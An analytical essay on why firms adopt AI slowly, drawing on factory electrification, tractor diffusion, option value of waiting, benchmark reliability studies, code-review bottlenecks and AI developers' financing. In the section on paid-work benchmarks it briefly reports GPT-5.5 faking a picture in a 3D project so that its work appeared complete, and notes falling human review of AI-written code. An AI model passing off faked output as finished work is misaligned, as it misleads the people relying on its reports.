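Wages also rose at about the time that electrification paid off. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. This made labour-saving factory layouts more valuable. For three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year. David and Wright attribute this faster growth to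 the combination of electrification and a changed labour market, so the 1920s don't show how quickly factories would have reorganised if wages had stayed low.

### Tractors and horses

American farmers bought tractors slowly in the 1920s and quickly after 1940, although the price of a typical tractor, adjusted for inflation, was about the same in both periods. Many economists concluded that farmers had been too slow. One study that Manuelli and Seshadri cite estimated that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

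Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether friction was needed to explain the slow spread of tractors. In their model, farmers rent tractors, horses and land each year and choose the most profitable mix. They aren't tied to horses they bought earlier, short of credit, or held back by having to learn to drive. Manuelli and Seshadri used actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, along with an estimate of how much tractors had improved, based on the prices and features of almost every tractor model on sale between 1919 and 1955. Their model closely reproduced the spread of the tractor, including the S-shaped curve.

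Tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so a farmer who bought in 1950 got much more for about the same money. Wages also mattered. Horses took more labour than tractors, so keeping them made sense when labour was cheap. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. If wages had stayed at their 1910 level, the model predicts that farmers would have had about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s than they did. The shortfall is far larger when quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

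If an economist treats a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 one, farmers seem to have been slow to adopt tractors. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI, since surveys record whether a firm uses "AI" but not which model it has tried.

The result is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's settings to match the number of tractors relative to output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. They also smoothed prices and wages over five years, which they admit partly stands in for the adjustment costs that the model leaves out. After 1940, farmers also kept many horses that the frictionless model predicts they would have given up by then, which is what one would expect if switching to tractors was costly.

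Their model also takes the improvement of tractors as given. If friction slowed sales and so left manufacturers with less money or experience to build a better tractor, the model would attribute the resulting delay in adoption to the tractor's immaturity rather than to friction.

Gross found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors could do only some kinds of farm work. They spread rapidly among the farms that needed that work, but reached other farms and crops only after manufacturers had made them more versatile. A national adoption rate of, say, 20% could thus combine near-saturation in a few uses with almost no adoption elsewhere. Programming may be AI's equivalent of those early uses. On Gross's account, rapid adoption by programmers and slow adoption by other office workers would be a sign that AI is not yet general enough. Another possible explanation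 is that programmers start with better records of their work.

### Waiting for the next version

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg pointed out in the 1970s that a firm may also put off adopting a technology that is already good enough because it expects a better one soon. If it buys now, its machine may soon be obsolete, so keeping the old method can be rational even when the new one is better. News that a technology is improving fast can therefore slow its adoption.

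The rental price of a tractor in Manuelli and Seshadri's model captures this effect. Someone who buys a tractor for $p_t$, rents it out for a year and then sells it for $p_{t+1}$ has to charge at least

$$q_t = p_t - \frac{p_{t+1}}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is the interest rate. If a $1,000 tractor will fetch $900 next year and interest is 5%, the owner has to charge about $143. If a much better model is on the way and the old one will fetch only $700, the charge rises to about $333. The tractor is the same in both cases, but more farmers will find it cheaper to keep a horse.

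*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the same reasoning to firms buying AI. A firm can install AI throughout its operations now, run a small trial, or wait until next year to decide. If it installs AI now, it starts earning at once, but it will get only part of the improvement in next year's models because it has built its procedures and controls around this year's. A trial earns nothing directly but teaches the firm how to use AI, so the firm will get more from whatever it installs later.

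Leaving out interest, uncertainty and anything the firm learns from full installation, the values of the three choices are

$$\text{install now} = m_0 - I + m_0 + \rho(m_1 - m_0)$$

$$\text{trial} = \max\big((1+\ell)m_1 - I,\ 0\big) - p$$

$$\text{wait} = \max(m_1 - I,\ 0)$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are what the firm would earn in a year from this year's AI and from next year's, $I$ is the cost of installation, $\rho$ is the fraction of the improvement that an installed system captures, $p$ is the cost of a trial, and $\ell$ is how much better the trial makes the firm at using AI.

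Suppose AI would save a wholesaler $100,000 this year and cost $120,000 to install. An installed system captures a quarter of any improvement. A trial costs $10,000 and makes the wholesaler 20% better at using AI.

| Choice | Next year's AI would save $120,000 | Next year's AI would save $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Install now | $85,000 | $130,000 |
| Run a trial | $14,000 | $230,000 |
| Wait | $0 | $180,000 |

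When progress is slow, the wholesaler should install AI now. When progress is fast, installing now is worth more than it is under slow progress, but it is the worst of the three choices. In Tewari's model, a firm that installs early can't pay to install again. If it could, installing now would be worth $160,000 instead of $130,000, which is still less than the value of waiting. If the system were easy to upgrade and captured more than three-quarters of the improvement, the wholesaler should install it now even when progress is fast.

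Uncertainty also favours waiting. If next year's AI is equally likely to save $100,000 or $500,000, the average is still $300,000, so the value of installing now doesn't change. The value of waiting rises to $190,000, because the wholesaler can decline to buy if the new model would save only $100,000.

In the fast case, the wholesaler rightly turns down an investment worth $130,000. So even a well-run firm, with none of the conflicts that held back Sialkot, may not take a profit as soon as Patel's argument requires. The firm holds back because it is confident in the technology, so it would be a mistake to infer that it has a low opinion of AI.

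Tewari works for a venture investor. The model shows that waiting can be rational, but not that it is common. It includes only two dates and leaves out competitors, who might take the wholesaler's customers while it waited. A firm that waited would face the same choice the following year, and would wait again only if it still expected a large improvement compared with what current AI could earn. As evidence that firms do hold back for this reason, Tewari cites Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI invested less after the public launch of a popular assistant in late 2022. Those firms may also have invested less because they feared for their own products.

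If many firms were running trials, AI use would be fairly common but have little effect on productivity, which is roughly what Yotzov and colleagues found. But unreliable models would produce the same pattern, and so would slow reorganisation. A better test would be to ask firms that have run a successful trial why they haven't expanded their use of AI, and whether they would if they knew that next year's models would be no better.

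### Where to start the clock for AI

If earlier technologies spread slowly because they were immature, slow uptake today is a sign that AI is unfinished, as Patel says, and history gives no reason to expect a long lag once it is finished. If they spread slowly mainly because of friction in adoption, the lag will persist even when AI is good, and Narayanan's estimate of decades is a reasonable guess.

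The starting date makes an enormous difference:

| Change | Measured from the invention or first use | Measured from when it began to pay widely |
|---|---|---|
| Steam overtakes water power in American factories | about 95 years | about 10 years |
| Electricity reaches 78% of factory drive capacity | 46 years | 12–15 years |

The last figure is counted from the fall in electricity prices in 1914–17, which favors the immaturity explanation. It would be 32 years if counted from 1897, when the Keating factory opened, or 25 if counted from 1904, by which time most observers expected individual motors to take over on nearly all large tools.

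A forecaster who ignores the starting date can easily count the same years twice. Suppose he expects AI in 2030 that could do any office job profitably. If he adds electricity's 46 years, he will put its full effect in 2076. But those 46 years include the time engineers spent improving motors and building power stations, and his 2030 date already allows for the corresponding work on AI. With a lag of 12–15 years, the full effect would come between 2042 and 2045, and with 25–32 years, between 2055 and 2062. A forecaster who counts from ChatGPT's release in 2022 can fairly use the 46-year figure, because AI was then far from finished.

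A technology that is still improving may take a long time to become widely useful. Steam engineers needed about 80 years to get from Watt's patent to engines that suited most of manufacturing. The historical cases show that adoption can be low while a technology steadily improves into one that nearly everyone will want, but we can't tell from them how long the equivalent work on AI will take.

Factory electrification is hard to use as evidence for either explanation, because the redesigned factory was both a better technology and a reorganisation. Smaller, cheaper motors were an improvement in the product, while the need to tear down serviceable buildings was friction. Learning to arrange machines in the order of the work was partly an improvement and partly friction. The first firm to try it faced a slow and uncertain reorganisation, but later firms had a known design to follow, which in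 effect made electric power a better product. David and Wright note that Henry Ford openly promoted the details of his assembly line, which helped other manufacturers copy it during the 1920s.

Much of what firms are learning about AI may be of this sort. If one insurer works out how to organise claims handling around AI, others can copy the method or buy it as a package, and will need less time than the first. A long lag for the first firms is therefore weak evidence of a long lag for the rest. But if unwritten rules differ between firms as much as Mollick thinks, firms will have less to copy from each other.

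How long adoption is delayed also depends on what has to be replaced. A mill building or a dam could last for decades, and its owner had little reason to abandon it early. An office has less physical capital to protect, and most of its software needs replacing sooner than a mill did. But some banks still run thirty-year-old code, and staff may spend a whole career building skills that AI makes less valuable. Even so, offices are unlikely to need exactly as long as factories did.

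AI might also help with its own installation, whereas an electric motor couldn't survey a factory and draw up a better floor plan. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that skilled workers used to figure out how to apply new technologies, and that AI could take over this role.

In North Carolina, such help would have been useful to a mill owner who didn't know how to arrange a factory around electric motors, but much less useful to one who couldn't raise the money or whose mill was too far from a power station. AI that could reorganise a company without much help would also be far more capable than the systems most firms have tried, so their slow progress in installing today's models is a poor guide to how long they would take to install it.

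## Whether benchmarks hide shortfalls that show up at work

If firms are holding back because AI is still immature, as mill owners once held back from steam, tests should show what AI can't yet do. But models score highly on many tests, so this explanation holds only if those tests leave out something that jobs require.

### What a test leaves out of a job

A benchmark might ask an AI to match 200 invoices to a bank statement. A wholesaler's clerk does much the same every week, but the job also involves things that the test omits:

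- *Unstated context.* The clerk knows that one customer pays two invoices at a time and that another always rounds down. A test has to supply whatever the AI needs, or a failure would only show that the question was unfair.
- *Long duration.* Most tests end after a few hours or days of work, while the clerk has to live in March with whatever she filed in January.
- *Unclear success criteria.* Someone has to mark a test, which favours tasks with a right answer. No answer key shows whether to chase a late payer or keep the customer's goodwill.
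- *Learning over months.* An AI usually starts each test afresh and gets no credit for improving at one particular job, the ability that Patel thinks today's models lack.
- *The cost of undetected errors.* A misspelt name and a payment to a fraudster may each count as one wrong answer.

Undetected errors alone can decide whether AI is worth using. Take the time the clerk needs for one task as the unit of cost. The AI gets a task right with probability $p$. The clerk spends $c$ checking the result, misses a share $m$ of the errors and redoes the tasks where she finds one. Each missed error costs $L$. Ignoring the price of the AI, the average cost per task is

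$$c + (1-p)(1-m) + (1-p)\,m\,L$$

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, and the clerk misses a fifth of the errors. If a missed error costs as much as five tasks, the total is 0.28 and AI saves most of the clerk's time. If a missed error costs as much as 50 tasks, the total is 1.18 and the firm is better off without AI, although the AI would score 90% on a test in both cases. (Clerks make mistakes too. If one in a hundred of her own tasks contained a missed error, her cost in the second case would be 1.5, and AI would win after all.)

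### From half the time to nearly every time

METR mainly reports time horizons at a 50% success rate, because that rate is the easiest to estimate. Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert between success rates. He assumed that an AI is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, measuring the task by the time a person would need. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

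$$S(t) = 0.5^{t/h}$$

On this model, an AI that has an even chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate $p$ is

$$T_p = h \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

A 16-hour horizon at 50% therefore implies about 5 hours at 80% and about 14 minutes at 99%.

Ord's model implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found them four to six times shorter. METR later found a similar gap for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

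Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and withdrew his assumption of a constant rate. If failures come early, a model does better on very long tasks than the simple formula predicts and worse on short ones. The table compares the constant rate with two other curves, both drawn to pass through METR's figures for Mythos Preview:

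| Assumed curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 16 hours | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Hamilton's type of curve (Weibull) | 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| METR's type of curve (log-logistic) | 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

A model that completes two-day tasks half the time might therefore be almost completely reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes, but nobody knows the true figure. Ord reports that when Hamilton fitted both curves to METR's full results, their estimates of the 99% horizon differed by a factor of 20. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR said in 2025 that it had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

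### Bad luck or the wrong kind of task

These curves pool many different tasks, which makes them hard to interpret. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, most successes on long tasks will come from the safer kind. The success rate then declines slowly with task length, and the failure rate seems to fall during a task even if each task's risk per minute is constant. Ord raised this possibility himself in a footnote, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't rule it out.

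Running an AI on the same task several times helps show whether its failures are random or tied to particular tasks. An AI that succeeds half the time might fail at random, or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and never on the rest. If it tries every task twice, it will succeed both times on 25% of tasks in the first case and on 50% in the second. Zhao cites work by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all runs of a task in METR's data ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that requiring success on four out of four attempts shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3. If every task carried the same constant risk of failure per minute, the factor would be four.

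So AI failures depend more on the task, and less on luck, than Ord's original model suggests. Zhao finds no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task, and some evidence that it rises for the strongest models, as it would if mistakes compounded. This result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data, and Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint.

It matters a lot to an employer whether AI fails at random or on particular kinds of task. If it always fails on the same kinds of invoice, the wholesaler can learn which ones to keep for the clerk. This works because the same kinds of invoice recur every week, so it works less well for a consultant whose next project is unlike anything the firm has given to AI before.

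METR's tasks also leave out much of what is listed above. Ord notes that software can score all of them, that the AI never has to deal with other agents, and that limits on resources are lax. METR's researchers found in 2025 that models still struggled in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to search for relevant information. The suite has only about 200 tasks, few of them long, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The 80% horizon is also uncertain. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which it changed by about a factor of ten after accounting for tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length.

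### Consistency, and knowing when to ask for help

Narayanan has said that his team found reliability improving far more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, his co-authors on that work, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as finding facts on the web and combining them. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks (out of 50) that earlier work had cleared of errors. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

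| | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | They ran each task five times and compared the results, steps and costs | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many still stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | They asked the model how confident it was and compared that with the result | Stated confidence had become more accurate on average, but models had not clearly got better at telling their good answers from their bad ones |
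| Safety | They used another model to count broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

Their overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

A flat score doesn't mean that users saw as many failures in 2026 as in 2024. The measure of consistent results is

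$$C = \text{average over tasks of } (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which the model completed the task. It rewards a model for getting the same result each time, whether right or wrong. A model that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. One that completes each task 10% of the time scores 0.64, and so does one that completes each task 90% of the time. Any employer would much prefer the second. This is how METR's 80% horizons could double about as fast as its 50% horizons while Rabanser and colleagues found almost no progress on GAIA.

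Their finding about confidence is more worrying for employers. On τ-bench, newer models were generally better at telling which of their answers were right, but on GAIA they were not, and some of the latest were worse. The clerk has to check everything if the model can't tell which of its answers are doubtful. In the formula for the clerk, a model that flagged those answers would reduce both the time she spends checking and the share of errors she misses.

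These failures clearly reveal missing abilities, because no IT department or unwritten rule interfered and the researchers did little more than reword the tasks or run them again. But the evidence is limited to two benchmarks, with only one software set-up tried on each. The researchers also note that coding assistants spread widely despite patchy reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. A system that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone.

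### Tests built from paid work

Two benchmarks test work closer to what employers pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that clients had already bought from freelancers. There are 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They include architectural drawings, animated advertisements and song arrangements, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. The AI gets the brief and the client's files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

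At the launch in October 2025, the best AI met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to about 4% by February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking with 41.3%, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports. The top score thus rose about sixteenfold in about a year, doubling roughly every three months.

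Some of the rise came from better testing. The first models had an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The early scores therefore probably understated what the models could do. But better testing is unlikely to explain the gap between Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% in November, and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9% on the same ranking. Progress was also uneven across developers. Anthropic makes the Fable models. The best model from any other developer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.8%.

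Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones, so time horizons don't describe this kind of work. The models couldn't transcribe music or try out a video game, even when a person could do so quickly, but they finished in minutes some work that takes a person hours. The hardest projects for AI were those with many parts that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

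Cost matters as well. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while the clients had paid freelancers about $580 on average. At the November success rate, an acceptable result would cost about $360 with the same budget. The buyer would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable results, because automated checking is not yet reliable enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human evaluators on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, which was obvious only to someone who opened the 3D model.

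OpenAI's benchmark covers a much wider range of jobs, and AI does much better on it. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, write tasks based on their own work, such as a price quotation for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's. In the first results, in October 2025, the best models approached the quality of the professionals' work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional on 74% of tasks.

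Both tests cover paid work, but in the same month the best AI was good enough for 74% of the tasks on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are mostly written documents and spreadsheets that take about seven hours, whereas the index has more work with pictures, sound and 3D models. Experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, while the index uses jobs that clients had already paid for.

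Both tests give the AI all the information it needs and no chance to ask the client questions. A third benchmark that Brand and Burnham review, APEX-Agents, makes the AI work among unrelated files and half-finished projects. Its tasks take bankers, consultants and lawyers only about two hours, but the best model completed 30% of them. The clutter may explain some of the difficulty, although the people who wrote the tasks also revised them to make them harder for AI. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score on any of the three would show that workers could delegate many tasks, but not that AI could take over their jobs.

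Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The result is hard to attribute to an employer being slow to adopt AI, since Epoch studies AI and wanted to know how well the models would do.

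### More code and not much more software

Studies of programmers measure what happens after AI enters a workplace, so their results can also reflect obstacles unrelated to the model. The best-known study, the trial Patel mentioned to Amodei, is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for, and the developers took 19% longer on those tasks. They were working on software they knew very well, with tools that now look primitive.

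METR's follow-up, reported in 2026, found signs of a speed-up but probably understated it, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Their reluctance suggests that they found AI useful, though developers in the first trial had also thought that AI was making them faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company whose managers told programmers to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of proposed code changes, and the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the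 total also grew, the number of changes with no human reviewer rose about ninefold.

This looks like a bottleneck in the company, but part of the delay comes from the model. The same thing would have happened if management had hired many fast human programmers and few reviewers. The company also accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes, which suggests that the code was usable. But even after adjusting for their larger size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval and drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers were evidently more careful with them. If the code had been as dependable as a trusted colleague's, the delay would have been shorter.

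Review has declined elsewhere too, although AI may not be the direct cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of changes that people reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for other changes. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few prolific people probably produced most of it. Among a group labelled "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

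The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows developers' work through to its users. It combines data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes that developers saved by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that work alone. But releases of finished software rose by only about 30%, according to Robeco's *Code vs. ship* (2026). Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

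They estimate that AI and human effort are poor replacements for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A standard production function with that elasticity shows how severe the constraint is:

$$Y = \left[a\,C^{-3} + (1-a)\,H^{-3}\right]^{-1/3}$$

Here $Y$ is releases, $C$ is coding and $H$ is everything else that people do to get software out, each set to 1 before AI. If 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, $a$ is about 0.57. Unlimited coding would then raise releases only to 1.33 times their old level, so faster coding has already delivered nearly all it can. If the rest of the work also became twice as productive, releases would rise to 2.3 times their old level. (The function is a rough illustration, and it treats the two kinds of work as entirely separate.)

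Whether this counts as a shortfall depends on what the rest of the work involves. Today's models can't dependably test a product thoroughly and decide when it is ready, and an AI that could would relieve some of the constraint. A manager who waits for a quarterly release date is a different kind of obstacle, and so is a user who already has enough apps, because better AI won't give that user more time to use new ones.

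### Shortfalls that have closed

Earlier shortfalls have shrunk, which is a reason to be wary of calling current ones permanent. In October 2025, AI failed to satisfy the client on 97% of freelance projects, but thirteen months later the figure was 59%. Rabanser and colleagues found that early models' stated confidence was unreliable, but it has since become noticeably more accurate. By early 2025, METR's researchers had already seen newer models adapt to their mistakes much better than a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat them.

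If a shortfall in reliability closes at a steady pace, it amounts to a delay, and horizons give a rough idea of how long. Suppose horizons at every success rate double in $D$ months. The 99% horizon then reaches today's 50% horizon after

$$D \times \log_2\frac{T_{50}}{T_{99}}$$

months. With Ord's constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is about 69 times the 99% horizon, or six doublings. That takes about three and a half years at the seven-month pace he used, and 22 months at the 3.6-month pace that Faisal reports. If the 99% horizon of Mythos Preview is only two minutes, the wait is about five years at the slower pace and 32 months at the faster one. METR's evidence that horizons grow in step covers success rates of 50% and 80%. Nobody has shown that the rarest failures disappear at the same rate.

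The record of closed shortfalls may also overstate AI's progress. Developers can train a model on any weakness that someone has turned into a test, so the weaknesses that benchmarks measure will tend to be fixed first. The weaknesses that matter most to the shortfall reading are the ones no benchmark measures, and rising scores reveal little about them. Fable 5.2 set its record on the freelance projects but still fell short as an Epoch employee. Its sister model, Mythos 5.2, showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, according to Anthropic's own assessment, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model cited loosely relevant research and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work, faults that are hard to turn into a test with an answer key.

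Employers can discover weaknesses that benchmarks miss, but their experience soon goes out of date as new models replace the ones they tried. Complaints that have persisted across several generations of models deserve more weight. One is inconsistent results, which Rabanser and colleagues found in models from both 2024 and 2026.

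## Whether slow adoption slows the development of AI itself

Employers' complaints about AI are evidence of its limits, and their decisions not to buy it may also slow its improvement. Sales help pay for the computing power that developers use to build better models. Customers also help developers learn what real work involves and give them a reason to favour some abilities over others.

### Ordering data centres before the revenue arrives

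Amodei told Patel that ordering $1 trillion a year of computing power in advance would ruin Anthropic if revenue came to only $800 billion. The shortfall could easily be much larger. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, so reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2027 would take two more years of tenfold growth. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach $250 billion, and if the tenfold growth came a year late, it would reach $100 billion.

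A safe order therefore depends on the lowest plausible revenue, not on the revenue Amodei expects. He was confident about the technology but less sure how soon trillions of dollars would follow, so he ordered less. Uncertainty about the speed of adoption can limit construction even if adoption turns out to be fast.

Demand then grew faster than developers had prepared for. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not enough to buy the computing power needed to meet it. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic's caution would probably hurt it.

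Weak demand can even help research for a while. In Amodei's simplified example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for computing power. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research. If customers pay only $90 billion, serving them takes $30 billion of the computing power, which leaves $70 billion for research. The developer trains a stronger model, but it loses $10 billion and will find it harder to raise money for the next one.

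Unexpectedly strong demand, by contrast, raises profit and leaves less computing power for research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes Anthropic's first operating profit, of close to $1 billion in April–June 2026, which fits this account.

### How long investors can pay

Investors have been willing to fund AI well ahead of sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt funding a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the largest loan. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, though part of the difference is because they are repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

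The two largest independent developers now depend on investors to very different degrees. The figures below for revenue, cash flow and OpenAI's cash come from DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026), a Turkish article based on a report in The Information. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the growth in spending. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's cash and commitments, and Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) gives OpenAI's plan.

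| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | about $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth in spending on computing power | fourfold a year | threefold a year |
| Cash flow | $2.6 billion from operations, July–September | –$45 billion expected in 2026, –$40 billion in 2027 |
| Cash in hand | $131 billion in June | over $100 billion by the third quarter |
| Planned spending on computing power | about $800 billion | $856 billion |

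(OpenAI's quarterly revenue implies a run rate of about $40 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays a source's figure of $50 billion in October, with $70 billion projected for the end of the year. The "near $70 billion" that Axios reported in September was therefore probably a projection.)

OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. On that forecast, which already assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion in 2027, its current cash would run out in 2028. If revenue stayed at this year's $35 billion and spending went ahead as planned, the company would burn $110 billion in 2027, which could exhaust its cash that year. Serving fewer customers would save some money, but only if OpenAI could get out of its contracts for the computing power.

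Anthropic could sustain its spending for longer. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that its November share offering raised $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for the company, and that technology firms invested another $26 billion. Together with the cash it held in June, that gives it more than $230 billion. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing power. Without sales, the money would last almost six years at that rate, or about 19 months if spending kept quadrupling every year.

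Investors' patience is hard to predict. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, yet two weeks later they bought the largest share offering on record. Investors can evidently fund losses for another year or two, but they are unlikely to fund plans of $800 billion or more unless sales grow enormously.

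### Turning a funding slowdown into years

If computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a hundredfold increase takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

years. That is 2.9 years at fivefold growth and 5 years at 2.5-fold growth. Both rates are realistic. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that leading developers could keep increasing the computing power they use for training fivefold a year for another year or two, by shifting more of their chips to training. Meanwhile the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

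Better software offsets part of the slowdown, because a more efficient training method has much the same effect as more chips. How much it offsets depends on whether software keeps improving at its old pace. The table assumes that software efficiency triples every year while computing power grows fivefold:

| Time for a hundredfold step | Fivefold growth | 2.5-fold growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
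| Computing power alone | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 2.2 years |
| With software, which keeps its pace | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 0.6 years |
| With software, which slows in proportion | 1.7 years | 3.0 years | 1.3 years |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that software would slow in proportion. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and in their model only the computing power for experiments limits how fast they find them. This leads to a simple rule:

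$$g_H = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

Here $g_H$ is the growth rate of time horizons and $g_C$ that of computing power. The term $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon grows for each 1% of extra training compute, with software unchanged, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the percentage gain in software efficiency for each 1% of extra compute for experiments. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of horizons. If the model also includes human researchers, and hiring continues as before, the growth rate of horizons still falls by about 45%.

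As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. Horizons grew with computing power roughly as the rule predicts, though the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays than the rule implies.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers still have more progress to make towards them when the slowdown begins.

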